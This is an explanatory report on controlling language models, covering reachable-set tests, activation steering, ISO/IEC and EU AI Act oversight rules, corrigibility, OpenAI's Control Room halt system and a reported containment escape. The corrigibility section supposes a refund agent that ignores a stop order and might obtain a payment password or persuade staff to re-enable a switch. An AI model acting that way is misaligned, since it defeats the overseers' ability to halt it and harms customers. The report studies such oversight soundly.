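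Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose y₀ is (0, 3) and the target is (0.5, 0), so d = 3. Let g be 10, e^α be 2 and L be 1. The right-hand side is then 0.2k, so no prompt of 14 tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of 15 tokens passes the test but still fails, because cancelling the 3 in y₀ uses up all its influence and leaves the output at (0, 0). The prompt also has to push the output towards the target, which takes at least 20 tokens in this example.

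A real model has many heads in many layers, and from the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the vectors of the starting text. Bhargava and colleagues say that extending the analysis to several layers is an open problem.

### A conversation as a control system

A gradient search can turn up prompts that nobody would think of typing, and somebody who makes ordinary requests may get much less out of the same model. Cheng and colleagues presented a way of measuring this at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They treat a conversation as a control system in which time moves in turns:

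xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here x₀ is the starting text, each u is a message from the user and each later x is a reply from the model. The function φ is the model, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a black box, and h measures a property of the reply, such as its length.

The *reachable set* of a starting text contains every measurement that some series of messages can produce after t turns. The *controllable set* contains the measurements reachable from every starting text. For example, suppose the only starting texts are "Hi", which can lead to replies of 2, 3 or 5 words, and "Hello", which can lead to replies of 3, 5 or 8 words. The controllable set then contains only 3 and 5.

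Nobody can check every starting text, and a single unusual one could leave the set empty. So the researchers also define an *α-controllable set*, which contains every value that at least a share 1 − α of starting texts can reach. With α = 0.1, a value belongs to the set if at least 90% of starting texts can reach it.

They also relax the definition in two ways to make it more practical. They divide a continuous score into bins and ask only whether the model can produce outputs that score in each bin. They also choose a distribution of user messages, and count a bin as reachable only if at least a share p of messages drawn from that distribution lead to it. This rules out relying on a prompt that works but that only one user in a million would type, which Bhargava and colleagues would count.

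### How many conversations a test needs

To estimate one reachable set, the tester starts m conversations from the same text, with messages drawn at random, and notes which bins the replies hit. If a bin has at least probability p, all m conversations miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For this to be no more than δ_R, the tester needs

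m ≥ log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)

and in any case at least N conversations.

To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats this for k starting texts and keeps only the bins that turn up every time. A bin that fewer than 1 − α of starting texts can reach survives all k rounds with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the total weight of the bins kept by mistake. That weight stays below ε, except with probability δ_C, if

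k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

This assumes that all k reachable sets are complete. The confidence in the final result is therefore only (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

The last factor matters a great deal. In their main experiment, the researchers score formality from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, which gives ten bins, and set p = 0.05, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Suppose a tester carelessly sets both δ_R and δ_C to 0.05, hoping for 95% confidence:

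- Each starting text needs log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations.
- The number of starting texts is log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so 57.
- The overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%.

Each of the 57 reachable sets has a 5% chance of being incomplete. To restore overall confidence to 95%, the tester can set δ_C to 0.025 and δ_R to 0.0004. This takes 64 starting texts with 198 conversations each, or 12,672 conversations instead of 5,928. The researchers' software searches for the combination that requires the fewest conversations.

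The formulas are conservative because they hold for any model. In a check with one model on the formality task, about 40 conversations per starting text were enough to reach a confidence level for which the formula requires 104.

The method can also reject a bin that belongs in the set. Suppose that exactly 90% of starting texts can reach some bin and the rest never do. The bin is in the α-controllable set for α = 0.1, but the chance that it stays in the estimate after 64 rounds is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The estimate is only certain to contain the bins that every starting text can reach, although Cheng and colleagues say that it always contains the whole α-controllable set. When they report that a model is not fully controllable, the reason may be that one starting text out of several dozen could not reach a bin.

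### Asking for a story that is 25% formal

The formality experiment used three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the openings. The user then asked for a story with a formality percentage drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and a separate classifier scored the reply. If the score missed the target, the next message included the score, the target and whether the reply was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had five turns.

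Without examples in the request, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, although their controllable sets grew over those turns. All three tended towards formal text. In a second version, the first message included five one-sentence sample stories, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to a sentence that begins "Kind sir" at 100%. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with five examples gave more control than five turns of feedback without examples. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

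The feedback gives the model both its score and the target, and sometimes the score moved steadily closer to the target. When the user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65%, its first attempt, about being tired of the weather, scored 12.27%. The second, about being fed up with the rain, scored 25.24%.

But the scores often overshot the target. When the user asked the same model for 96.31%, its first reply scored 99.72%. It then wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After two more corrections and two more variations, it went back to "at once". All these scores are within the experiment's tolerance of ten points, so the attempt counts as a success, but by then the feedback was having no useful effect.

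The researchers tested versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without examples in the prompt. The controllable share of the formality scale grew with model size across the whole range. The average gap between the requested and actual formality shrank mostly among the smaller models and levelled off at around 4 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model still had an average gap of about 0.25, while picking a formality at random would give a gap of 0.33.

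Being controllable in this sense is different from doing what the user asks. Two image generators reached every level of colour saturation, which counts as full coverage, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1. Some message leads to each level, but the user doesn't know which. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B was usually right when asked for an odd or an even number, but failed the controllability test because it got stuck after some openings.

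Results also varied by task in ways that would be hard to predict. Gemma3-4B reached the whole formality scale when given examples. When the user asked for sentences with a given average word length, it reached 61% of the range, compared with only 7% for Qwen3-4B. Yet Qwen3-4B performed perfectly on odd and even numbers, while Gemma3-4B wasn't fully controllable.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of messages, openings and measurement, and changing any of them means starting again. The openings they used had nothing to do with formality, which made the task easier. The method can't explain why a model fails, because it doesn't examine the model's internal workings. It also requires a lot of computation when there are many bins, so for complicated properties they suggest using coarse bins such as "safe" and "unsafe". The models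 were also tiny by the standards of late 2026. The trend with size suggests that larger models would cover more of the scale, but it gives less reason to expect them to match the requested number.

### Adding a vector instead of a prompt

A developer who runs the model on their own computer doesn't have to go through words. They can change the activations directly.

A language model processes each token in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. If h_k is the list after layer k, and the developer adds a vector u_k to it, then

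h_(k+1) = f_(k+1)(h_k + u_k)

This has the form of a control system, except that the time steps are layers instead of seconds or turns. The added vector is the input. The output is usually the score of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled texts to predict a property such as toxicity from the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get the score w·h.

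The vector u has as many entries as h, so a single addition can turn any activation pattern into any other. In Kalman's terms, the system is controllable because B is the identity matrix, which gives the controllability matrix full rank from its first block. But the reachable patterns include ones that no text would produce, and most of those would presumably make the model write nonsense. It therefore makes sense to change the score as required and disturb everything else as little as possible.

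So what is the smallest shift that brings the score to a target t? The shift has to satisfy

w·(h + u) = t, or w·u = t − w·h

Any u can be split into a multiple of w and a part at right angles to w, so u = c·w + r with w·r = 0. Then w·u = c|w|², which doesn't depend on r. The right-angled part makes the shift longer without affecting the score, so the shortest solution has r = 0. That leaves c = (t − w·h)/|w|², and

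u = (t − w·h)·w / |w|²

If w = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and t = 8, the score is 3, which is 5 short of the target. Since |w|² = 25, the shift is 5/25 times (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The new activation is (1.6, 0.8), and its score is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8. Changing only the second number would also reach the target, but would take a shift of length 1.25.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) builds a method on this formula. (An earlier version was titled *Linearly controlled language generation with performative guarantees*.) The user chooses a permitted range for the score. If the score is already in the range, the method does nothing. Otherwise, it makes the smallest shift to the activation that brings the score to the nearest end of the range. If the probe gives a probability, the user's limit must first be converted to the scale of w·h. For example, a 1% toxicity limit becomes t =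 ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

The method repeats this at each controlled layer for every token the model writes. Each shift affects later layers, so finding the smallest total shift over all layers is too complicated to do exactly. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore find the smallest shift for each layer separately, though a different combination of shifts might have a smaller total.

### From the probe score to the text

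The method guarantees that, after the shift, the probe score at that layer is in the permitted range, whatever the prompt was. This follows from the algebra, and Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed it on the models Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B for toxicity, negative sentiment and whether the text is in English or Spanish.

Controlling the probe's reading doesn't guarantee control of the text, just as holding a thermometer in your hand can bring it to 20°C without warming the room. To extend the guarantee to the text, Cheng and Amo Alonso need the probe to be right at every point the activations can reach, which they say rarely holds. On texts held back from training, their probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. The shift may also push activations into regions that no training text produced, where the probe's accuracy is unknown.

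In practice the text followed the score, though loosely. The lower the permitted toxicity or negativity, the fewer toxic or negative continuations the models wrote, but even the most extreme setting didn't eliminate them. The method also worked less well when the prompt was already toxic or negative.

Language was the easiest property to control. When the method steered English prompts towards Spanish, a separate classifier gave the continuations an average probability of 99% of being Spanish for Llama and Mistral, and 91% for Gemma. On kinds of text that the probes hadn't seen in training, Llama and Mistral still scored fairly well, with 89% and 93% even on computer code. Gemma dropped to 61% on speeches from the European Parliament and 29% on code, often writing in French or Portuguese instead. The formula for the shift was the same in every case, so the failure was in the link between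 the probe's score and the language of the text.

Cheng and Amo Alonso use "control" for what they do to the activations, which comes with a guarantee, and "steering" for the effect on the text, which has no guarantee.

### Feedback across the layers

This method uses feedback in the ordinary sense, because the shift depends on the activation the model has just computed. Many older activation steering methods don't use feedback. In those methods, the developer runs the model on two sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless ones, averages the activations for each set, and takes the difference. The developer then adds this vector, multiplied by some strength, to the activations every time the model runs.

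*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods correspond to a proportional controller, which makes a correction in proportion to the current error. Here the error is the difference between the two averages.

A proportional controller can settle short of its target, as happens in the heated house from the first section. If it is 5°C outside, the target is 20°C and the thermostat runs the furnace at 10% of full power for each degree below the target, the house settles at 16.25°C. At that temperature the furnace runs at 37.5% and replaces the heat that the house is losing. The thermostat would produce more heat only if the error were bigger. Engineers call this gap a steady-state error. Running the furnace at 60% of full power per degree brings the house to about 19.2°C, but the temperature swings above and below that value for hours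 before it settles.

The usual remedy is to add two more terms. Nguyen and colleagues compute the steering vector for layer k as

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the difference between the averages at layer k and the three K's are adjustable strengths. The second term, called the integral, adds up past errors. It keeps growing as long as any error remains, so in the house it would raise the furnace to the 50% that 20°C requires. But it tends to overshoot, because the accumulated sum takes a while to unwind. The third term, the derivative, reacts to how fast the error is changing and slows the approach.

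They prove corresponding results for the layers of a model, assuming that no layer amplifies differences too much. With only the proportional term, a lasting disturbance leaves a lasting error. The integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that a shift can influence. Adding the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger. In Qwen2.5-3B, the measured errors behaved as predicted. The error levelled off above zero with the proportional term alone, went past zero and came back when the integral term was added, and settled near zero with a smaller overshoot under the full controller.

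The practical benefit is smaller than one might expect from these curves. On 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the full controller cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best proportional method cut it to 0.68% and 1.21%. The full controller's advantage is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, although it appears in both models. The controller also slightly lowered Gemma2-2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 53.1% to 51.3%, and made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

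The error in this controller is an average over training texts, which the developer measures from layer to layer before anyone uses the model. The developer uses this feedback to compute the vectors, which are then fixed. During a conversation the method uses no feedback, so it applies the same vectors whether the reply is polite or foul. The theorems are about the average gap between two groups of activations. They don't guarantee any particular reply's probe score or anything about its text, so the evidence that the method reduces toxicity is purely experimental.

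## The human ability to intervene, redirect and stop

When an AI agent is about to refund the wrong person, a manager needs to be able to interrupt it, take over its task or switch it off. A good prompt or steering vector changes what a model writes, but it doesn't give the manager this ability. Engineers who write standards for AI systems also call it controllability, and an international specification has defined the term since April 2024.

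### The terms in the ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller, an authorised person or another external agent, acts through control points such as a switch. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the controller is human, so a system that only another program can stop could meet it, although most people would hesitate to call that human control.

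The definition of the verb "control" comes from software engineering. To control a system is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output and correct the system when the two differ. This is feedback, the method a thermostat uses.

In a *transfer of control*, the old controller releases a set of control points and the new one takes them over. The transfer itself doesn't change what the system is doing. Suppose a supervising program watches the refund agent at night and the manager takes over at nine. If the program releases the pause button at nine and the manager's screen takes 20 seconds to load, nobody can pause the agent during those 20 seconds. The program could instead keep control of the pause button until the manager confirms the takeover, a step the specification mentions as optional. The specification also warns that both the AI system and the external agent can introduce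 uncertainty during a transfer.

The *cost of control* covers the resources used to control the system, such as time, energy and material, as well as any side effects on the outside world. This is much broader than the control energy in Kalman's theory. Pausing the refund agent for an afternoon takes almost no energy, but it might leave 200 customers without an answer.

A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain one. So an agent that has paid every refund correctly so far is still in an unsafe state if nobody could stop it or nobody knows what it is doing.

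In an *out of control state*, which is one kind of unsafe state, the system can't listen for feasible control instructions or can't execute them. The instructions must be feasible, so a car that can't stop within one metre at full speed isn't out of control for that reason. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication, limited resources, security and "system defection" (presumably a defect) among the possible causes. A system can therefore be out of control without any intention to escape, for example because its server is overloaded.

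ISO/IEC also hold that an AI system doesn't control itself. They describe a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes it controllable. In the shoe company, the language model is part of the first system and the pause button is part of the second.

### Two conditions, compared with Kalman's

The specification gives two conditions for achieving controllability:

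- The system can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

The conditions resemble Kalman's observability and state controllability, but they apply to a different kind of state. Kalman's state is a list of numbers, such as a cart's position and velocity. For ISO/IEC, a state is a stage of operation, such as "running" or "paused", so millions of different activation patterns might all belong to the state "running". Designers have some choice in how they divide operation into states. ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for tests, be visible to qualified people through tools such as logs, and be reachable through defined operations.

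When a system has only a few states, an engineer can check which ones are reachable by drawing arrows between them. Say the refund agent has four states: reading, paying, paused and handed over to the manager. Kalman's definition would require 12 routes, one from every state to every other. The manager needs at least three, one to "paused" from each of the other states, and these have to be fast. If the software checks for a pause command only between tasks and a payment takes ten seconds, the route from "paying" to "paused" could take ten seconds, which is too slow if the manager needs the agent to stop within two.

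In other respects, the ISO/IEC definition requires more than Kalman's. The cart with only a speed sensor is controllable in Kalman's sense, but ISO/IEC count the ability to see the state as part of controllability. A refund agent with a perfect pause button and no logs therefore wouldn't qualify. This requirement makes sense for a manager, who has to know when to press the button. The closest match in control theory is the design of feedback from sensor readings, which requires a system that is both stabilizable and detectable.

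Kalman's equations have no counterpart to the word "accept". In x′ = Ax + Bu, the term Bu is added to the rest, so the input acts on the system directly, as a push acts on a cart. Software can ignore an instruction, misread it or leave it in a queue, and a language model can also reply that it would rather finish its task first.

### What neighbouring standards mean by "control"

ISO/IEC took their definition from their own AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and they list related standards in which "control" has the same meaning or a different one. A company buying a product with "controls" should probably check which meaning applies.

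ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, differs the most. It uses "control" to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A rule that two employees must approve any change to the refund policy is a control in this sense, but it won't stop an agent that is already running.

The report on functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, uses the word in two ways. To control risk is to assess and reduce it repeatedly, which is again a management activity. To control equipment is what the controllability specification means. (Car engineers use "controllability" in yet another sense, for how easily drivers can avoid harm after a fault.)

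ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, treats "user controllability" as part of usability and emphasises the interface. The controllability specification focuses more on the functions behind the interface. A clearly labelled pause button that isn't connected to anything might do quite well under ISO/IEC 25059 but would fail the controllability specification.

Two other documents agree with the specification. ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness, describes letting an operator take over from the AI as a way for designers to achieve controllability, though it doesn't define the term. ISO/IEC 23053, on machine learning, describes reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, as a way to achieve a control purpose. Chin and colleagues use "control" more broadly than any of these documents, to include setting goals and reliably achieving them.

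### The European Union's requirement for human oversight

The ISO/IEC specification is voluntary, but it calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, designers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

The article's fourth paragraph lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The remaining three abilities, which the *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes in full, are:

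- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

How much each of these helps depends on what the system does. If an AI ranks job applicants and a recruiter decides whom to invite, the recruiter can disregard a bad ranking, and a stop button adds little. A stop button matters much more if an agent acts by itself every few seconds, because there may be no time to disregard anything and some of its actions can't be reversed.

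For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

The Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A night-shift employee who needs a director's permission to press the stop button would be unlikely to have the necessary authority.

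The Act's high-risk rules, which include Article 14, do not apply yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed these rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

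One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August, but they missed both dates. A company that follows an officially published European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard existed for high-risk systems, and it dealt with quality management. Companies therefore can't yet rely on a European standard to show that their stop button is good enough, and following the ISO/IEC specification doesn't create the same legal presumption.

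The refund agent probably wouldn't fall under Article 14, because answering complaints about boots isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the agent pays the wrong customers, the shop will have to rely on whatever stop function it chose to build.

### Four ways to obey "Please stop the car!"

A system that must halt "in a safe state" may not be able to stop as soon as a person presses the button. For example, the refund agent might first mark an order as refunded and then send the money. If it stops between these two steps, the order is recorded as refunded but the customer has no money. ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes the *atomic operation*, which a system is guaranteed to perform completely or not at all. If the refund is atomic, the agent can stop only before or after it. This is safer, but a stop command may have to wait for a payment to finish.

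Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car would respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway | Almost nothing |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder | When and where to stop |
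| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the first rest stop | When and where to stop, and what the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | When and where to stop, what is good for the passenger, and whether to stop at all |

The machine decides more in each row than in the one above. With explicit control, the passenger decides nearly everything by telling the machine what to do. With delegated control, the passenger doesn't need to say anything, and Yampolskiy describes the AI as being in control.

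The best kind of control depends on why the passenger spoke, so the table is not a ranking from crude to sophisticated. If the car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour and the next rest stop is 20 kilometres away, aligned control brings the passenger there in ten minutes. That is fine for someone who needs a toilet but far too slow for someone who has smelled smoke. A car that infers intentions well will usually tell the two cases apart, perhaps from the passenger's tone of voice. When it gets this wrong, the passenger needs an order that the car will carry out without interpreting it.

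Yampolskiy doesn't consider literal obedience desirable, because orders can conflict, language is ambiguous and a machine can carry out an order in a way that nobody intended. He wrote in 2022 that people had explicit control over assistants such as Siri. Agents built on language models now have to interpret most of what people tell them. If the manager writes "refund the lady with the boots", the refund agent has to work out which customer, which order and how much.

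Yampolskiy also sees problems at the opposite extreme, where a machine decides everything and people are at its mercy. This is part of his broader argument that people can't fully control advanced AI.

A designer can use different kinds of control for different orders. The car could interpret ordinary requests generously and also have a red handle that makes it pull over at once, whatever it thinks the passenger wants. Article 14's stop button would fall under implicit control, since the machine has to find a safe way to halt but doesn't have to consider whether the person really meant it. Even a car under delegated control could have such a handle, which would let the passenger end any trip but not choose where to go. A car under explicit control can't follow the passenger's orders if its microphone is broken.

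### A willing machine and a working switch

The broken microphone illustrates the difference between an AI that is disposed to obey and an arrangement in which people can stop it. Yampolskiy follows a common division of methods for controlling very capable AI. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example with a restricted environment or a shut-off mechanism. Motivational control is the attempt to design the AI so that it isn't motivated to cause harm.

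In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They argue that a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being switched off or having its preferences changed, since either would usually interfere with its goals. They also want a corrigible AI to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that people can correct any other systems it builds.

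Corrigibility in this sense is a property of the AI, while the controllability of the whole system also depends on software, hardware and staff. In the refund agent's case, either property can be present without the other.

The first case is a corrigible model in a bad arrangement. The model stops without arguing whenever it reads an instruction to stop, but the company processes the night's mail as a single batch, and the software adds every new message to the end of the queue. At two in the morning the manager sees that the agent is refunding the wrong orders and types "stop". There are 600 emails ahead of this message, and each takes 20 seconds, so the model reads the instruction at 5:20 and obeys it immediately. The model was corrigible throughout, but for three hours and 20 minutes it was in what ISO/IEC would call an out of control state, because the instruction hadn't reached it.

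Now suppose the arrangement is good but the model isn't corrigible. Its training has made it so strongly inclined to finish tasks that, when the manager tells it to stop, it replies that customers are waiting and carries on. However, before each transfer the payment service checks a switch that the agent can't access. When the manager turns the switch off, no more money leaves the account. The agent may go on writing emails about refunds until someone also shuts down the computer it runs on, but neither step requires its cooperation.

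This second arrangement depends on the barrier between the agent and the switch. If the agent can find the password to the payment service, or persuade a tired employee that the switch is off by mistake, its unwillingness to stop becomes a serious problem. A corrigible agent wouldn't try either. It might also have warned the manager in the first example that stop messages were waiting in the queue. Each property makes up for some failures of the other, so a company has good reason to want both.

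A switch and a disposition to stop when asked also need different kinds of evidence. An engineer can test a switch by using it while the agent is working and timing how long the payments continue. A disposition is harder to test, because a model that stops when asked in a hundred trials might still refuse in a situation the trials didn't include.

### Refusing a model its next request

OpenAI has built a halt system that doesn't rely on the model to stop itself. According to OpenAI's post *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers, including training and evaluation, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 OpenAI post covering the period from a model's training to its public release, includes the system among its safeguards.

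*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that OpenAI uses other models to check a model's reasoning and actions while it runs. If they find a possible problem, the monitoring system can raise an alarm or automatically pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. A job has to keep sending requests to OpenAI's servers to run the model, and the servers check each time whether it still has permission. They refuse these requests once Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

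The model doesn't need to cooperate at any point. In the ISO/IEC specification's terms, the control point is the permission check, which is outside the model, and the controller can be a person or the monitoring system.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check, a stored copy of recent answers that spares the servers from looking up every permission each time. A job that has just lost its permission can presumably keep running until the stored copy expires. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and eventually make the halt immediate.

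Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly a model can do damage. If the refund agent had the same halt system and sent €80 to a wrong account every five seconds, it could make seven more payments, worth €560, after the decision to stop it. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach that decision. If the manager needs three minutes to notice the problem and decide, the total rises to 43 payments, or €3,440, and a faster switch would not prevent most of that loss.

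The check's location also limits what it can stop. Refusing a job's requests prevents the model from producing more output, but it doesn't undo what the model has already done. It also wouldn't by itself stop an ordinary program that the model had started earlier, because such a program can run without further model output. Stopping that program requires a control point somewhere else.

According to 凤凰网, if OpenAI's Control Room breaks, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication as one cause of an out of control state, but in this design it causes a halt instead. A major drawback is that a fault in one system can stop all of the company's research on its most advanced models. A company whose AI helped to run a hospital might reasonably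 choose differently, since a sudden halt there might not be a safe state.

A system for stopping a model must also work when it is needed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026, even though the monitoring had raised an alarm.

### Writing acceptance of shutdown into a model's rules

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) for public consultation. The draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

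These two prohibitions correspond closely to ISO/IEC's two conditions. A model that doesn't resist shutdown accepts an important instruction, and one that doesn't hide its reasoning shows the controller part of its state. But the code sets rules for the model's behavior, whereas the specification covers what the whole system can do. In that respect the code is closer to corrigibility, and it would not help the manager whose stop message is waiting behind 600 emails, because that delay doesn't come from the model resisting.

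Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that Microsoft's 37-page draft code is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. The draft describes what Microsoft wants from future models, so it is not evidence of how current ones respond to a stop command. Once the code is final, Microsoft will still have to train models to follow it and test whether they do, including when the order to stop arrives near the end of a long task.

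## Whether control theory's mathematics carries over to AI

An engineer can time how long payments continue after someone presses a stop button, but only in situations the engineer thinks to test. Control theory offers proofs that also cover untested situations, which is the main reason to want it for AI.

### The case for formal control theory

Perrier argues that much of the evidence about AI safety has this weakness. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, can show that the model withstood certain attacks but not that it will withstand others. Control engineers have long dealt with similar uncertainty by designing controllers that work for every system within a stated range.

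Suppose, for example, that the engineer knows only that the heated house from the first section loses between 8% and 12% of the difference between inside and outside temperature every hour. When it is 5°C outside, holding the house at 20°C takes between 40% and 60% of the furnace's full power, so the engineer can promise that the furnace is strong enough without measuring the heat loss more precisely. That would no longer be true if someone left a window open and the loss rose to 25%, because holding 20°C would then take 125% of full power.

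Perrier wants engineers to be able to combine such guarantees across the ten layers of an AI system. The controller in one layer would guarantee something specific, such as a reachable set or a limit on how strongly outputs respond to inputs, and the layer above would rely on it. For example, a guarantee about a model's replies has to allow for both randomness in its word choice and errors that training left in its weights. Without a shared mathematical description, a company that combines a new training method with an output filter can't easily tell whether one will undermine the other.

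One objection is that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory's mathematics. Perrier replies that control theorists have tools for uncertain systems and often make do with approximations. In one common method, the controller plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every step. This reply is reasonable, but somebody still has to supply the range of uncertainty, like the 8% to 12% for the house. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model, because changing one word of the prompt sometimes changes the reply completely and sometimes doesn't change it at all.

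### A toy model of training and behaviour

Perrier illustrates the approach with a toy model that connects two of the layers, training and behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, and u is the update that the training program applies to them. The output y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity, and c measures how much each weight contributes to that score. The developers want to bring the weights close to a target list w\* and the score close to a target y\*, without large updates. The standard solution uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the score and a feedback rule to choose the update from that estimate. Perrier writes that this combination is provably optimal "even though only y_t is observed".

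Controllability is trivial in this model because the update can change every weight separately. In Kalman's rank test, B is minus the identity matrix, so the first block of the controllability matrix already has full rank. Without noise or a penalty for large updates, the update u = w − w\* would reach the target in one step.

Observability also fails if the developers see only the score. Weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so A is the identity matrix, and the rows C, CA, CA² and so on are all identical. The observability matrix therefore has rank 1, even if the model has billions of weights. With two weights and c = (1, 1), for example, a score of 3 could come from the weights (1, 2) or from (50, −47), and watching the score for longer doesn't distinguish them.

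Noise makes this worse over time. Suppose that every training step adds an independent random error to each of the two weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The controller can keep their sum near its target, but it can't observe their difference, so errors in the difference accumulate. After 10,000 steps, they have a standard deviation of about 14. Perrier's formula for the filter assumes that the uncertainty about the weights settles to a constant level. With independent noise in two or more weights it never does, so the formula has no solution. A filter recalculated at every step would still be optimal over a fixed number of steps, but only in the sense that no other method could do better without observing the weights, and the result could still be bad.

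The developers can see the weights, because they are in a file on the developers' own computers. The system is therefore completely observable as well as controllable, and the developers don't need a filter. Perrier uses one because nobody observes the weights directly while the model is answering users, but this reason doesn't apply to the people who train it.

The difficulty is then all in w\* and c, which the toy model takes as given. A developer who knew the right weights could simply copy them into the model. (The feedback rule in the paper doesn't even contain w\*. As printed, it drives the weights towards zero, so it is correct only if w stands for the distance from the target.)

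The vector c is a smaller problem, at least for small updates. If a score varies smoothly with the model's outputs, developers can use backpropagation, as they already do in training, to calculate how each weight affects the score. But they have to repeat the calculation as the weights change, and they can't learn from it whether the score measures what they care about.

The equations also leave out the prompt. Differences between prompts have to be treated as noise, which the toy model assumes is random and of a fixed typical size. That is a poor description of a customer who tries one email after another until the refund agent pays. Perrier gives other equations that include an opponent, but using them requires specifying what the opponent can do and wants to achieve.

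AI researchers can still use control theory's definitions. The sampling method that Cheng and colleagues used on chatbots estimates a reachable set without equations for the model. However, its guarantee holds only for the kinds of messages and openings the tester sampled, so it does not provide a proof that covers untried situations.

### Starting from goals instead

Chin and colleagues begin with what people want to get done. They point out that influence over crops isn't enough, because a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The definition excludes goals that would be met even if nobody did anything, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone whose goal is to win the lottery without cheating isn't in control either, because nobody can do that reliably.

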